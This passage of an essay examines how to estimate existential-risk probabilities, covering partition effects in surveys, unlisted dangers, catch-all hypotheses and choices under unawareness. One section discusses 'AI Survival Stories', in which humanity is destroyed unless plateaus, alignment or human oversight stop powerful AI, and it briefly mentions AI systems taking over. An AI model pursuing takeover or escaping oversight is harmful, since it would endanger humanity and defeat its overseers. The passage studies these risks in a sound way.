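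An experiment could measure the pull directly by showing half of the respondents the original list and the other half a list that combined the two parts of "What failure looks like" into a single entry. Without the pull, the combined entry would get the same probability as the two separate entries together. With equal average supports and a *w* of 0.3, it would get about 29 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for the two together. A 4-point difference would be very hard to detect among 75 people who disagree as widely as these did, so the experiment would need a much larger group.

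### Ways to reduce the effect

The car experiment supports adding the missing causes to the tree, as long as each important cause gets its own heading, because more detail under the old headings made little difference. But a compiler who adds only ways a catastrophe could happen will probably raise the total. Support theory suggests also unpacking the alternative, that no catastrophe happens. For example, "no catastrophe from a pandemic" could become "nobody releases the virus", "health services contain it", "vaccines arrive in time" and "enough people survive to rebuild". Tversky and Koehler found that unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the event, though the two effects may not cancel out.

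Clear definitions should also help, because Russo and Kolzow identified ambiguity about categories as one of the causes. Choosing people who know the subject should help too. Skill in decision analysis alone does not protect people from being influenced by how the list is divided, but Fox and Clemen's results suggest that a virologist would be less influenced on an entry about pandemics than somebody with no knowledge of disease.

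The way a list is divided can also affect probabilities given as ranges. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which untrained judges' lower and upper probabilities changed with the partition. A range can still be a more honest answer than a single number, since someone who knows nothing about five dangers could answer "between 0 and 100 per cent" for each, instead of 20. But the compiler has to check whether the limits of the range depend on the list.

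A compiler can use several partitions to see how large the effect is. In the table with nuclear war, the stated probability for AI was 34 per cent with five entries and 31 per cent with ten, although the AI entry was the same in both. An equal share fell by 10 points, from 20 to 10 per cent, so a fall of 3 points in the stated probability implies a *w* of 0.3. The compiler can then subtract the 6 points that came from the pull towards an equal share, divide the remaining 28 by 0.7, and recover the analyst's support of 40 per cent. Real answers will be much messier. A person who sees both lists may remember the earlier answer and repeat it, while two groups of people may differ for reasons unrelated to the lists. A compiler who can't estimate *w* can still publish both figures, so that readers know how much depends on the headings.

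Another approach is to ask separately whether each catastrophe on the list will happen, for example "Will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, or not?" Every question then has two options, so splitting one entry no longer changes the answers for the others. Ding and Feldman asked how likely an event was to happen and how likely it was not to, partly to check that people were paying attention, since a careful person's two answers should add up to about 100 per cent.

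For rare catastrophes, though, this remedy can be worse than the problem, because each question pulls the answer towards 50 per cent, just as the yes-or-no wording raised the median estimate for the job applicant. If a reader's supports match Ord's figures and *w* is only 0.1, the pull adds 5 points to every entry in nine separate yes-or-no questions, and the nine answers add up to about 62 per cent instead of 19. The order of the entries would be correct in principle, but nuclear war would be at 5.09 per cent and natural pandemics at 5.01, and people don't answer precisely enough to show that difference.

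The compiler can remove the pull by subtracting one answer from another. Suppose the analyst from the nuclear war table, with a *w* of 0.3, answers yes-or-no questions about which kind of catastrophe it will be. Pandemics have a support of 30 per cent and AI has 40. The analyst would put "a pandemic or AI" at 64 per cent and "AI" at 43. The pull adds 15 points to both answers, so subtracting cancels it and leaves 21 points, which is 0.7 times the support for pandemics. If the compiler does this for every entry and scales the differences to add up to 100 per cent, the results are the original supports.

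*Interior Additivity* uses its model to propose a simple method for reducing partition dependence and reports preliminary evidence that it works. The paper is about continuous quantities, and a list of catastrophes is a harder case. A danger with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have to appear as a difference of 0.1 percentage points or less between two answers that most people would round to the nearest 5%.

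## Estimating the chance of what nobody has listed

Asking experts better questions can improve the probabilities of the named entries, but nobody can ask about a danger that no one has thought of. Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks is a personal judgement. For a firmer estimate, an analyst can estimate the total risk another way and subtract the risk from the named entries, or check how often past lists missed dangers that appear on later ones. Statisticians have a formula for species that nobody has caught yet, which might also work for dangers. An analyst can also list the ways of surviving, add up their probabilities and see how much is left.

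### Subtracting the named dangers from the total

If *T* is the total probability of an existential catastrophe and *S* is the combined probability of the named entries, the unlisted part is

*R* = *T* − *S*.

This is only useful if *T* comes from somewhere other than the list. Bostrom contrasts the direct method, which adds up the chances of specific ways of failing, with indirect methods, which start from general features of the world. He values the indirect methods because they depend on few guesses about future technology. They also cover dangers nobody has named.

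The best-known argument starts from the absence of any sign of extraterrestrial life. Somewhere between an Earth-like planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space, there must be at least one extremely improbable step, called the Great Filter. It may lie in our past, for example at the origin of the first self-replicating molecules or of sexual reproduction. If it lies ahead, perhaps almost every civilisation destroys itself once its technology reaches a certain level. Bostrom thinks that what biologists know about evolution is consistent with a filter in the past, so we can learn little from the argument for now. Finding life that evolved independently on another planet would be bad news, because it would suggest that the early steps are easy and that the filter is more likely to lie ahead.

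Another indirect argument, the Doomsday argument, treats each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live. We would be more likely to find ourselves this early in history if few people were still to come. Bostrom thinks the argument may be sound in theory but that our situation doesn't meet its conditions. In his own simulation argument, he argues that people who don't believe they are living in a computer simulation must accept either that humanity will almost certainly never reach a technologically enhanced stage, or that almost no civilisation that reaches it runs many simulations of its ancestors. The first possibility would be terrible news, though the second might be harmless.

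None of these arguments produces a figure for *T*. They also address a different question from a list such as Ord's, which covers one century. A Great Filter could be anything that stops a civilisation from spreading, at any time, including a contented choice not to spread. Bostrom's figure of at least 25 per cent can't serve as *T* either, because he reached it by combining the indirect arguments with his view of the specific dangers. Subtracting those dangers from it would use the same evidence twice.

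Even a good independent estimate of the total would leave the remainder very uncertain. Suppose the total is 20 per cent and the named entries come to 18, which leaves 2 for everything else. An error of a tenth in the total could double the remainder or reduce it to zero. If the analyst knows the total only to within 5 points and the named entries only to within 3, the remainder could be anything from −6 to 10.

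Rounding alone can distort an estimate of unlisted risk made by subtracting the listed risks from the total. Ord's named entries add up to about 15.7 per cent. Subtracting them from his total of 1 in 6 leaves about 1 per cent, less than a third of the chance he gives to unforeseen risks. If he had rounded the total to 1 in 5 instead, 4.3 per cent would be left.

New evidence about the total also has to be divided between the named entries and the unlisted part. Suppose a probe finds fossils of complex animals on Mars, and our analyst raises the total from 20 to 40 per cent. If the named entries stay at 18 per cent, the unlisted part rises from 2 to 22 per cent, but if everything doubles, it rises only to 4. The fossils alone are not enough to determine which is right. The analyst has some reason to give the unlisted part more of the increase, since a danger that destroys nearly every civilisation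 is probably one that most of them fail to see coming. But they might equally see it and fail to cooperate.

For natural dangers, subtraction does give a useful limit. The survival record that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues studied reflects every natural cause of extinction, including those nobody has named. If the combined risk is below about 1 in 8,700 per century, as the longest version of that record suggests, then the risk from unnamed natural dangers must also be below that. No comparable record exists for technologies that people have yet to invent.

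### Counting what earlier lists missed

If one generation's lists usually omit dangers that the next generation takes seriously, today's lists probably omit some too. Ord's table includes 14 dangers, counting those grouped under its broad entries: unaligned AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets, exploding stars, dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments.

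The 2002 list comes from Bostrom's paper. There is no standard list for 1950 or 1980, so those rows of the table are a rough reconstruction. They include a danger if scientists or officials had begun to discuss it as a large-scale threat by then, even if only privately.

| Year | Missing, out of 14 | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | About 7 | Unaligned AI, climate change, supervolcanoes, exploding stars, nanotechnology, microbes from other planets, aliens |
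| 1980 | About 2 | Supervolcanoes, nanotechnology |
| 2002 | 1 | Microbes from other planets |

Another compiler could easily change the 1950 figure by two or three. Novelists had written about aliens and murderous robots long before then. Engineered pandemics count as present only because governments had worked on germ weapons, though nobody could yet edit genes. The Bostrom row also needs a note because he mentions supervolcanoes and exploding stars but leaves them off his list of bangs as too unlikely.

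On these figures, five of the dangers arrived between 1950 and 1980, or one every six years, and two more arrived between 1980 and 2002, or one every eleven years. None of the 14 was new after 2002. Bostrom had left out microbes from other planets, but people were already worried about them in 1969, when NASA quarantined the first astronauts to return from the Moon for that reason.

The slowdown may come from how compilers write lists rather than from people having found nearly everything. A count of headings misses more discoveries when the headings are broader. Nuclear war was already on everyone's list in 1980. A few years later, scientists described how smoke from burning cities might block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter, a major discovery about how nuclear war could kill people that added no entry. In 2024 a group of scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise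 "mirror" bacteria, built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. Ord's table could include these bacteria under "engineered pandemics".

Dangers also take time to become widely recognized. Steele and Stefánsson note in *Beyond Uncertainty* that scientists discovered in the nineteenth century that human activity could warm the climate, but that the danger became relatively widely known only in the 1970s. A danger first described in 2015 might easily be missing from a list published in 2020. Anyone who counts dangers by when they were first described will therefore tend to undercount those from the most recent period.

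A count also treats every danger as equally important. Weighted by Ord's probabilities, the entries missing in 1950 make up at least 65 per cent of the risk he names, and those missing in 1980 make up at most 13 per cent. AI accounts for nearly all of the 1950 share, so how badly the 1950 compiler did depends on the probability given to unaligned AI, which is still disputed. A reader who puts it at 0.1 per cent instead of 10, and accepts the rest of the table, would lower the 1950 minimum to about 4 per cent.

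Some new fears also turn out to be unfounded. On Bostrom's account, the first man-made existential risk was the 1945 test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible. Bostrom still counts it as a risk at the time, because people have to act on the probabilities their evidence supports. Some of the dangers missing from today's lists may likewise prove harmless once somebody thinks of them and checks.

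The history does show that a mid-twentieth-century compiler who claimed to have a complete list would have been wrong. But it can't be turned into a probability of catastrophe without knowing how dangerous the missing entries are, which the count doesn't measure.

### What statistics about unseen species can measure

Biologists have a similar problem when they catch butterflies in a forest and want to know how many they have yet to see. The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, building on an idea from Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new species is

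number of species seen exactly once ÷ total number of observations.

Suppose an interviewer asks 100 experts to name the danger that worries them most. Forty say AI, 25 engineered pandemics, 18 nuclear war and 9 climate change. The other 8 each name something that nobody else does. Dividing those 8 answers by the total of 100 gives an estimate of the chance that the next expert will name a danger not yet on the list, about 8 per cent.

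This works because an answer picked at random from the 100 would be new to someone who had heard only the other 99 if it was one of the 8 that occurred once, and not otherwise. The next interview should be much like the one that gave this answer, so its chance of producing something new should be about 8%.

The 8 per cent describes what experts will say. It would be the same whether all the unmentioned dangers together had a probability of one in a billion or one in ten. A serious danger that nobody understands may come up in no interviews, while a harmless one from a recent film comes up in several.

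Biologists can use the estimate more directly because they count actual butterflies. Accident investigators can use it almost as directly because they count crashes rather than opinions about crashes. If investigators have studied 200 plane crashes and 12 had a cause that occurred only once, there is about a 6 per cent chance that the next crash will have a new cause. No existential catastrophes have been observed, so for them the formula becomes zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

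The estimate also depends on what counts as a species. If three of the eight unusual answers were supervolcanoes, asteroids and exploding stars, a compiler who called them all "natural disasters" would have only five answers that occurred once, and the estimate would fall to 5 per cent. The AI Risk Repository holds 1,725 entries, mostly in their original wording. If every wording is different and counts as its own species, the estimate is 100 per cent. If the 24 subdomains are the species, at most 24 of them can have occurred once, so the estimate can't exceed 1.4 per cent.

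The formula also assumes that each observation is an independent draw from the same pool. Experts who have all read *The Precipice* will repeat one another, which makes the list look more complete than it is. The method is still useful for deciding when to stop interviewing. If the estimate has fallen close to zero over the last few dozen interviews, more interviews with similar people will add little, and the compiler should look for different people.

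### Working from the ways of surviving

For the danger from AI, in a paper published in 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the usual calculation round. Instead of asking how AI could destroy humanity, they ask what could prevent it, over a period of a few thousand years. They count as destruction not only extinction but also a drastic, lasting fall in population and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They describe four "survival stories":

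- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI systems from ever becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Humanity survives if any one of these comes true, so destruction requires all four to fail. The calculation multiplies the chance that the first fails by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. Cappelen and colleagues work through several other characters:

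| Character | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Fan of a cultural plateau | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |

The columns for the four stories give the chance that each succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, but the pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times as high as the optimist's. A range of estimates for each story also widens when the four are combined. For someone who gives each story between a 5 and a 25 per cent chance, the paper puts the probability of destruction between roughly 24 and 81 per cent. The lower figure should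 be about 32 per cent, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316, but the range is still wide.

Despite this spread, Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5 per cent. To get the risk down to 5 per cent, someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80 per cent chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight a combined 75 per cent chance of doing so if the plateaus fail. They think that level of confidence is hard to defend. Competing developers have reasons not to stop, powerful systems may need the same resources as people, and oversight would have to keep working for a very long time.

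This method can also leave out possibilities. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out in a commentary that the four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, there might be many superhuman AI systems, most of them hostile to human interests, that prevent one another from taking over. People would then survive even though nobody had stopped AI from advancing, given it good goals or kept it under supervision. Multiplying the chances of the four failures ignores this possibility, so the product is an *upper* bound on the danger.

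The usual method instead gives a lower bound. An argument such as Carlsmith's describes one route to catastrophe, and adding up the probabilities of several such routes still leaves out the ones nobody has described. Dung proposes using both methods, so that the true probability lies between the two bounds. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

Adding a fifth survival story that covers every other way of surviving would make the list complete. Dung replies that logical completeness doesn't matter here, because a scenario affects the estimate only if somebody has considered it. Someone who has no idea what the fifth story contains can't say how probable it is. Widening an existing category doesn't help either. If "oversight" is redefined to include rival machines that hold one another in check, but the analyst didn't think about them when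 choosing a number for oversight, the number is still too low. The residual row on a catastrophe list has the same problem.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept in their reply that the product is an upper bound in principle, and they are willing to add the rival machines as a fifth story. But they doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might list illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter as reasons your friend wouldn't come, and it would be rather unusual for something else to be the cause.

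The disagreement is about *q*, the chance that some unlisted story saves humanity when the four listed ones have failed. The corrected probability of destruction is the old one multiplied by (1 − *q*), so the pessimist's 66 per cent falls to 59 if *q* is 10 per cent and to 33 if *q* is 50 per cent. The party comparison supports a small *q* only because people have been to many parties and know why guests stay away, but no one has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman machines.

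The gap between the two bounds also measures the probability of futures nobody has described. Suppose an analyst gives 10 per cent to all her destruction stories and 70 per cent to all her survival stories, with no overlaps. The lower bound on the probability of destruction is 10 per cent and the upper bound is 30. The 20 points between them belong to futures that fit none of her stories. These futures could end either way, so the probability of an unlisted catastrophe is somewhere between 0 and 20 per cent. She can narrow the gap by describing more futures of either kind.

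These bounds account only for the error that comes from leaving stories out. If she has overrated alignment, her upper bound may be too low, and if she has overrated a destruction story or counted it twice, her lower bound may be too high. The consistency check catches some of these mistakes. If she had given 35 per cent to destruction and 70 per cent to survival, her lower bound would be above her upper bound, because her probabilities would add up to more than 100 per cent. The check would not catch two wrong estimates that added up to 100 per cent or less.

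### Whether "something else" can have a probability at all

Philosophers of science faced this problem long before anyone raised it about extinction. In the Bayesian account of reasoning, scientists give each hypothesis a credence and revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. To apply the rule, they need the probability of the evidence under every hypothesis, including a catch-all hypothesis that all the others are false.

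Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the difficulty with the example of a food inspector. She believes that each dish from a careful kitchen has a 1 per cent chance of carrying salmonella and each dish from a careless kitchen a 20 per cent chance. She orders five dishes, and all five test positive. If she began by thinking the two kinds of kitchen equally likely, by Bayes' rule she should now be more than 99.9999 per cent sure that this one is careless. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had given that possibility a 1 per cent chance at the start, its probability would now be about 98 per cent.

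Before she thought of the strips, they were part of "something else". To weigh "something else" properly, she would have had to say how likely five positive tests were if something else was going on, and that depends entirely on what it was. She was right that five infected dishes fit a careless kitchen far better than a careful one, but wrong about how probable either kind of kitchen was overall.

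In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony recommended assigning no probability to the catch-all. He thought that probabilities make sense within the "local" universe of hypotheses that people seriously propose in a given investigation. Wesley Salmon went further in 1990, writing of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all, which he didn't regard as a genuine hypothesis. De Canson quotes both in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* and reports that most later writers have agreed with them that there is no principled way to choose the probability.

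The statisticians George Barnard and Dennis Lindley disagreed about how much this matters, in a discussion quoted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Lindley was content to give the unlisted hypotheses some probability ε and work out the other probabilities on the assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is true. Barnard objected that ε could be anything up to 1, and Lindley answered that he didn't care what it was "as long as it is not one". Barnard argued that if ε is left unspecified, probabilities from two investigations can't be compared.

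Suppose the compiler of a catastrophe list says that pandemics account for 30 per cent of the danger on it. If unlisted catastrophes make up 10 per cent of all the danger, pandemics account for 27 per cent of the total, and if they make up 60 per cent, pandemics account for 12 per cent. She can still say that pandemics are three times as likely as an entry with 10 per cent on her own list, but not that they are more likely than an entry with 20 per cent on someone else's, because that list may leave out a different share of the danger.

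The statistician L. J. Savage took a more favourable view of the catch-all in a 1962 discussion with Barnard, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2014) quotes. Savage called a "something else" hypothesis "quite workable" if you can tell yourself in good faith that it is rather improbable. A chemist asking for the melting point of a well-studied metal can do that, but someone listing future catastrophes would find it harder, given what people in 1950 had not thought of.

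The philosopher Kyle Stanford drew on that kind of history in 2006 when he wrote about "unconceived alternatives". He argues that because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors later accepted, today's scientists are probably missing some too. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* treats this as a challenge to eliminative inference, in which people rule out the available theories until one remains and conclude that it is true. An official who finds each danger on a list unlikely and concludes that the century will be safe reasons the same way. The conclusion doesn't follow if there are plausible dangers that no one has thought of.

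de Canson uses the same sort of history to argue that the catch-all *can* have a probability. Imagine being given a wrapped book by a friend who loves experimental literature. You can think of only two possibilities, a novel and a book of poems, but you have good reason to believe that it is neither. You know something useful about "something else" without knowing what it is. A physicist who knows how many fashionable theories have ended up in ruins may likewise be confident that the current ones will too. De Canson adds that ordinary hypotheses can be just as hard to judge. If you have never talked to your friend about novels or poetry, you may be less sure how those two compare than whether the book is something else.

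This seems right, and it shows that evidence can bear on the residual category. But her examples work because each comes with a record of how things turned out. The friend's taste is known, and the old theories did fail. A compiler of catastrophes has a record of dangers that people thought of later, but not of catastrophes that those dangers caused. That record supports the belief that the list is incomplete, but is much weaker evidence of how probable the missing catastrophes are. A range would reflect this uncertainty more honestly than a single number. Wenmackers and Romeijn likewise describe the catch-all with a set of probabilities, and de Canson says the imprecise approach deserves attention.

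### When somebody thinks of a new danger

How a compiler treats the catch-all also determines what happens to the other numbers when a new danger is added. According to the philosopher John Earman, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn discuss, a scientist with a catch-all can "shave off" part of its probability for each new theory and leave the probabilities of the old theories unchanged. Suppose the named dangers on a list total 15 per cent and the catch-all is 3 per cent. If somebody thinks of a new danger and gives it 1 per cent, the named dangers rise to 16 per cent, the catch-all falls to 2, and the total stays at 18.

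Earman wasn't satisfied with this, because it leaves less and less probability for later theories, although being proposed late doesn't make a theory less likely to be true. If each new danger took half of what was left of the 3 per cent, the tenth would get about 0.003 per cent. A compiler can avoid this by raising the residual when a discovery shows that there was more to find, but then the total changes after all.

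The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases, which they called Reverse Bayesianism. People who become aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between their old credences the same. An analyst might think that if a catastrophe happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that the cause is AI, 30 per cent that it is a pandemic and 20 per cent that it is nuclear war. If she then learns of a fourth danger and gives it 10 per cent, the others fall to 45, 27 and 18, so AI is still two and a half times as likely as nuclear war.

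The rule extends an old principle of cautious revision. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, sum up that principle as holding fixed any credence that the new experience doesn't directly affect. The rule fits the food inspector's case well, since thinking of the strips gave her no reason to change her comparison of the two kitchens. Wenmackers and Romeijn defend it, but Steele and Stefánsson, among others, reject it as a general rule.

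Nuclear winter is an example of how the rule might fail. Somebody who had thought only about blast and radiation, and then realised that smoke might block the sun, would have good reason to raise the probability of extinction through nuclear war relative to extinction through AI. The new idea would then change the ratio between two old entries. A defender of the rule could reply that the evidence about smoke justifies the change, and that the idea alone would not. In practice the idea and the evidence often arrive together, so a compiler who adds an entry should reconsider the old ones instead of just scaling them down.

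Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a catch-all belongs in a general account of how people reason. To understand "every other way the world might be", you would have to grasp all the possibilities, and by assumption you don't. They prefer to describe people's credences relative to the possibilities they are aware of at the time. When someone thinks of a possibility inconsistent with all of those, the set expands. When someone divides an existing possibility more finely, such as by splitting nuclear war into deliberate and accidental war, the set is refined. De Canson treats both changes as refinement, with new dangers split off from a catch-all that was there from the beginning.

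Without a residual category, a list's total tends to rise as new dangers are discovered. In the example above, it would have risen from 15 to 16 per cent instead of staying at 18. A compiler who expects new dangers to add about 3 points in the end has reason to add those points now.

Steele and Stefánsson accept that people can predict that they will become aware of more possibilities without predicting which ones. For such people, they allow a "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities a person thinks she may have left out of her reasoning, not for everything that is logically possible. This is much more manageable for someone compiling a risk list, because people can at least look for evidence about "dangers to civilisation this century that we may have overlooked".

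Their example is a conservationist in Australia in the 1920s who is deciding whether to release a moth that eats prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She considers whether the moth will eat the cactus, but it doesn't occur to her that the moth might become a pest itself. The real moth did control the cactus, although some other animals released in Australia to control pests did great harm. Someone making the same decision today could use the record of earlier releases to count how many had effects that nobody expected. That would give her a rough frequency for surprises she couldn't name in advance.

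## Choosing what to do when the unlisted part is large

A funder may settle on a figure like Ord's 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-caused risks, or on a range too wide to help much, but she still has to decide what to fund. Whether her options would change the unlisted dangers should matter more to that decision than how large those dangers are.

### When the residual category changes the answer

Suppose she is choosing between actions A and B. To find the expected value of an action, EV for short, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Let p(i|A) be the probability of scenario i if she does A, and v(i|A) how good the future would then be on average. The difference between the two actions is

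EV(A) − EV(B) = Σ [p(i|A)v(i|A) − p(i|B)v(i|B)] + [p(r|A)v(r|A) − p(r|B)v(r|B)].

The sum covers the named scenarios, including those in which nothing goes badly wrong, and r is the residual category. If A and B leave the residual equally probable and equally bad, the last bracket is zero, however big the residual is. A funder choosing between a vaccine factory in Leeds and one in Lyon could believe that an unlisted catastrophe had an even chance of happening and still ignore it, because both factories would presumably affect it equally.

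Unlisted risks affect the choice between actions when those actions change them by different amounts. Ord's table gives a 1 in 30 chance each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-caused risks. Suppose an existential catastrophe scores 0 and a future without one scores 100, ignoring the chance that people saved from a pandemic later suffer a different catastrophe. A programme that cuts the pandemic risk by a tenth then lowers the total risk by 0.33 percentage points and raises the expected score by 0.33 points. If the programme also raises the unforeseen risk by a tenth, its net gain is zero.

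A large programme of work on viruses could add to the unforeseen risk, though nobody can describe how, since a danger that has been described is no longer unforeseen. The mousepox researchers set out to control pests and found a way to defeat a vaccine, and a large programme might well turn up something comparable. It might also reduce the unforeseen risk, for instance by training people to notice strange outbreaks early.

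The same calculation works for other entries in the table:

| Risk that the programme cuts by a tenth | Gain, in percentage points | Rise in unforeseen risk that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI (1 in 10) | 1 | 30% |
| Engineered pandemics (1 in 30) | 0.33 | 10% |
| Nuclear war (1 in 1,000) | 0.01 | 0.3% |
| Asteroids and comets (1 in a million) | 0.00001 | 0.0003% |

The last column gives only the break-even point, which the funder has to compare with the side effects each programme could plausibly have. A telescope survey probably does very little to the rest of the world, while a programme that changes how companies build AI could do a great deal. The column therefore doesn't show that asteroid work is the most likely to backfire.

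### When survival itself could be good or bad

Any probability that a programme removes from one entry has to go to other entries. In the pandemic example, it all went to futures with a score of 100. Some of the futures in which people survive may contain vast suffering, and preventing extinction makes those futures more likely too.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97 per cent of the futures in which humanity survives score 100 and 3 per cent contain vast suffering. Extinction still scores 0. The value of the pandemic programme then depends on how bad we think vast suffering would be.

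| Score for a future with vast suffering | Average score if people survive | Effect of the pandemic programme |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 94 | +0.31 |
| −1,000 | 67 | +0.22 |
| −5,000 | −53 | −0.18 |

Three funders could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether the programme does any good.

A programme that prevents extinction nearly always changes the residual term, even if it creates no new danger, because it makes survival more likely, along with any unlisted futures survival might lead to. For someone who scores vast suffering at −3,000, survival is worth 7 points on average if the 3 per cent covers every way such suffering could happen. If ways that nobody has thought of add another 2 percentage points, the average falls to −55. For someone who scores vast suffering at −100, those 2 percentage points would lower the average only from 94 to 90.

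### Assuming that the unknown effects cancel

The simplest response is to set the residual bracket to zero, which is clearly right in some cases. If you leave for work five minutes late, you slightly delay other drivers, which changes when some of them conceive children, and those children's descendants may include a tyrant or a great peacemaker. The effects could be enormous, but as far as you can tell, leaving on time is just as likely to produce the tyrant, so the unknown effects make no difference to the expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

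She contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, in which you have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects of A tend to be better than those of B, other reasons to think they tend to be worse, and no clear way to weigh the two sets against each other. The pandemic programme looks like an example. It would train more people to alter viruses, which is a reason to expect more unpleasant surprises, but it would also help governments react faster, which is a reason to expect fewer. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these two effects were exactly equal.

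One way to tell the two apart is to add a small benefit to one side, which would break a true tie. If nothing favours leaving for work early or late, and somebody offers you £10 to leave late, you should leave late. If the funder learns that the programme would also save one person from drowning, she has another reason to support it, but she probably still can't say whether it is good for the long-term future.

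DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, considers a person who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realizes that the campaign might help hostile AI systems take over by winning them human sympathy. She now has to decide how much more pessimistic to be about the drawbacks she still hasn't thought of. The one she found may be a sign of others, or it may have been the only serious one. To judge this, she would need to know how likely she was to notice each kind of effect, which she doesn't know. If she assumed before the discovery that the unknown effects cancelled exactly, it is hard to see why the remaining ones should still do so.

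Cancelling is still a sensible rule when options differ in small or arbitrary ways, as Leeds and Lyon do. It is much less convincing for the choices people usually want a catastrophe list to settle, such as whether to work on pandemics or on AI.

### Treating the known effects as a sample

A funder can instead assume that the effects she knows about are typical of the ones she doesn't. If she has found 12 side effects of the pandemic programme, all about equally important, and 8 are good, she might expect about two thirds of the undiscovered ones to be good. Auditors and pollsters routinely reason this way, and it doesn't require the undiscovered good and bad effects to cancel out.

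But auditors choose their samples at random, and DiGiovanni points out that people don't discover the effects of their actions that way. The resulting bias could make acting look better or worse than it is. People who like to act may think mainly of reasons why acting would help, while people who fear risk may think mainly of what could go wrong. Which effects people think of also depends on their interests, what they happen to read, and which ideas caught on early among the people around them.

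The table shows how much this matters. In each row the funder has found the same 8 good effects and 4 bad ones, but she has a different chance of noticing each kind.

| Chance of noticing a good effect | Chance of noticing a bad effect | Good effects in total | Bad effects in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 20 | 10 |
| 50% | 20% | 16 | 20 |
| 20% | 50% | 40 | 8 |

If she notices good effects much more easily than bad ones, most of the programme's effects are bad, even though most of the ones on her list are good.

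DiGiovanni argues that she shouldn't assume she is unbiased just because she can't tell which way she is biased. Not knowing the direction of a bias doesn't give her grounds to think it is zero, and he rejects cancelling for the same reason.

How serious this is depends on whether anyone can check the effects, as a conservationist can from the record of animals released to control pests. It might be possible to check a pandemic programme's effects over the next ten years in a similar way, but not its effects over the next ten thousand. Those long-term effects make existential risks seem so important to many of the people who list them.

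### Favouring broad work

If unlisted dangers make up a large share of the total risk, it seems natural to spend money on measures that would help whatever the danger turns out to be. Aird draws roughly this conclusion from Ord's table, in which the entries for unforeseen risks and other human-caused risks are about 33 and 20 times as large as the one for nuclear war. When Aird was writing, three of the seven problems that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recommended working on did not target a particular danger: research into which problems matter most, building the effective altruism movement, and improving how institutions make decisions. Aird thought these would be among the best ways to deal with unforeseen risks, because they help people identify, handle or rule out many kinds of danger. He added that Ord's figures measure only the size of the risks, not how much a donation or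 a career could reduce them.

Resilience has similar advantages. A way of producing food without sunlight would help even if the sky went dark for a reason that no list included.

The case for broad work gets stronger as the unlisted part grows. On Ord's figures, a broad programme that cut every entry by 1 per cent would lower the total by 0.19 percentage points. A programme against engineered pandemics alone would have to cut that risk by 5.7 per cent to match it. If the true figure for unforeseen risks were 1 in 5 instead of 1 in 30, the broad programme would lower the total by 0.36 points, while the narrow one would still lower it by 0.19.

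The argument for broad work is weakest in assuming that such work lowers every risk. Better institutions may also speed up science, and a wiser, richer society may build dangerous machines sooner. If the programme cut every other risk by 1 per cent but raised the risk from AI by 1 per cent, it would remove 0.09 percentage points of risk and add 0.1, a slight increase overall. A narrow programme may have fewer ways to go wrong because it affects fewer things.

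Supporters can appeal to history. Someone in 1800 who wanted to help later generations couldn't have named engineered pandemics or unaligned AI, but would probably have done well to promote peace, learning and good government. This is real evidence, but it depends on whose welfare one counts. Progress since then has also produced factory farming, and someone who gives a lot of weight to animal suffering might think that progress made the world worse.

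DiGiovanni separates two conditions that a project must meet. Its goal must be good once everything is taken into account, which he calls *outcome robustness*. The project must also move the world towards that goal without side effects that outweigh the benefit, which he calls *implementation robustness*. Broad and narrow projects tend to fail different conditions. A broad goal such as wiser institutions seems safe, but it is hard to say which projects would bring it about. A narrow project such as a vaccine stockpile would very likely save lives in a pandemic, but it is unclear what kind of long-term future the survivors would have.

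### The case for suspending judgment

If none of these responses fills in the residual bracket, perhaps nothing does. DiGiovanni concludes from three premises that anyone who wants to do what is best for everyone, however distant in space or time, can't say that any course of action is better than any other, or better than doing nothing.

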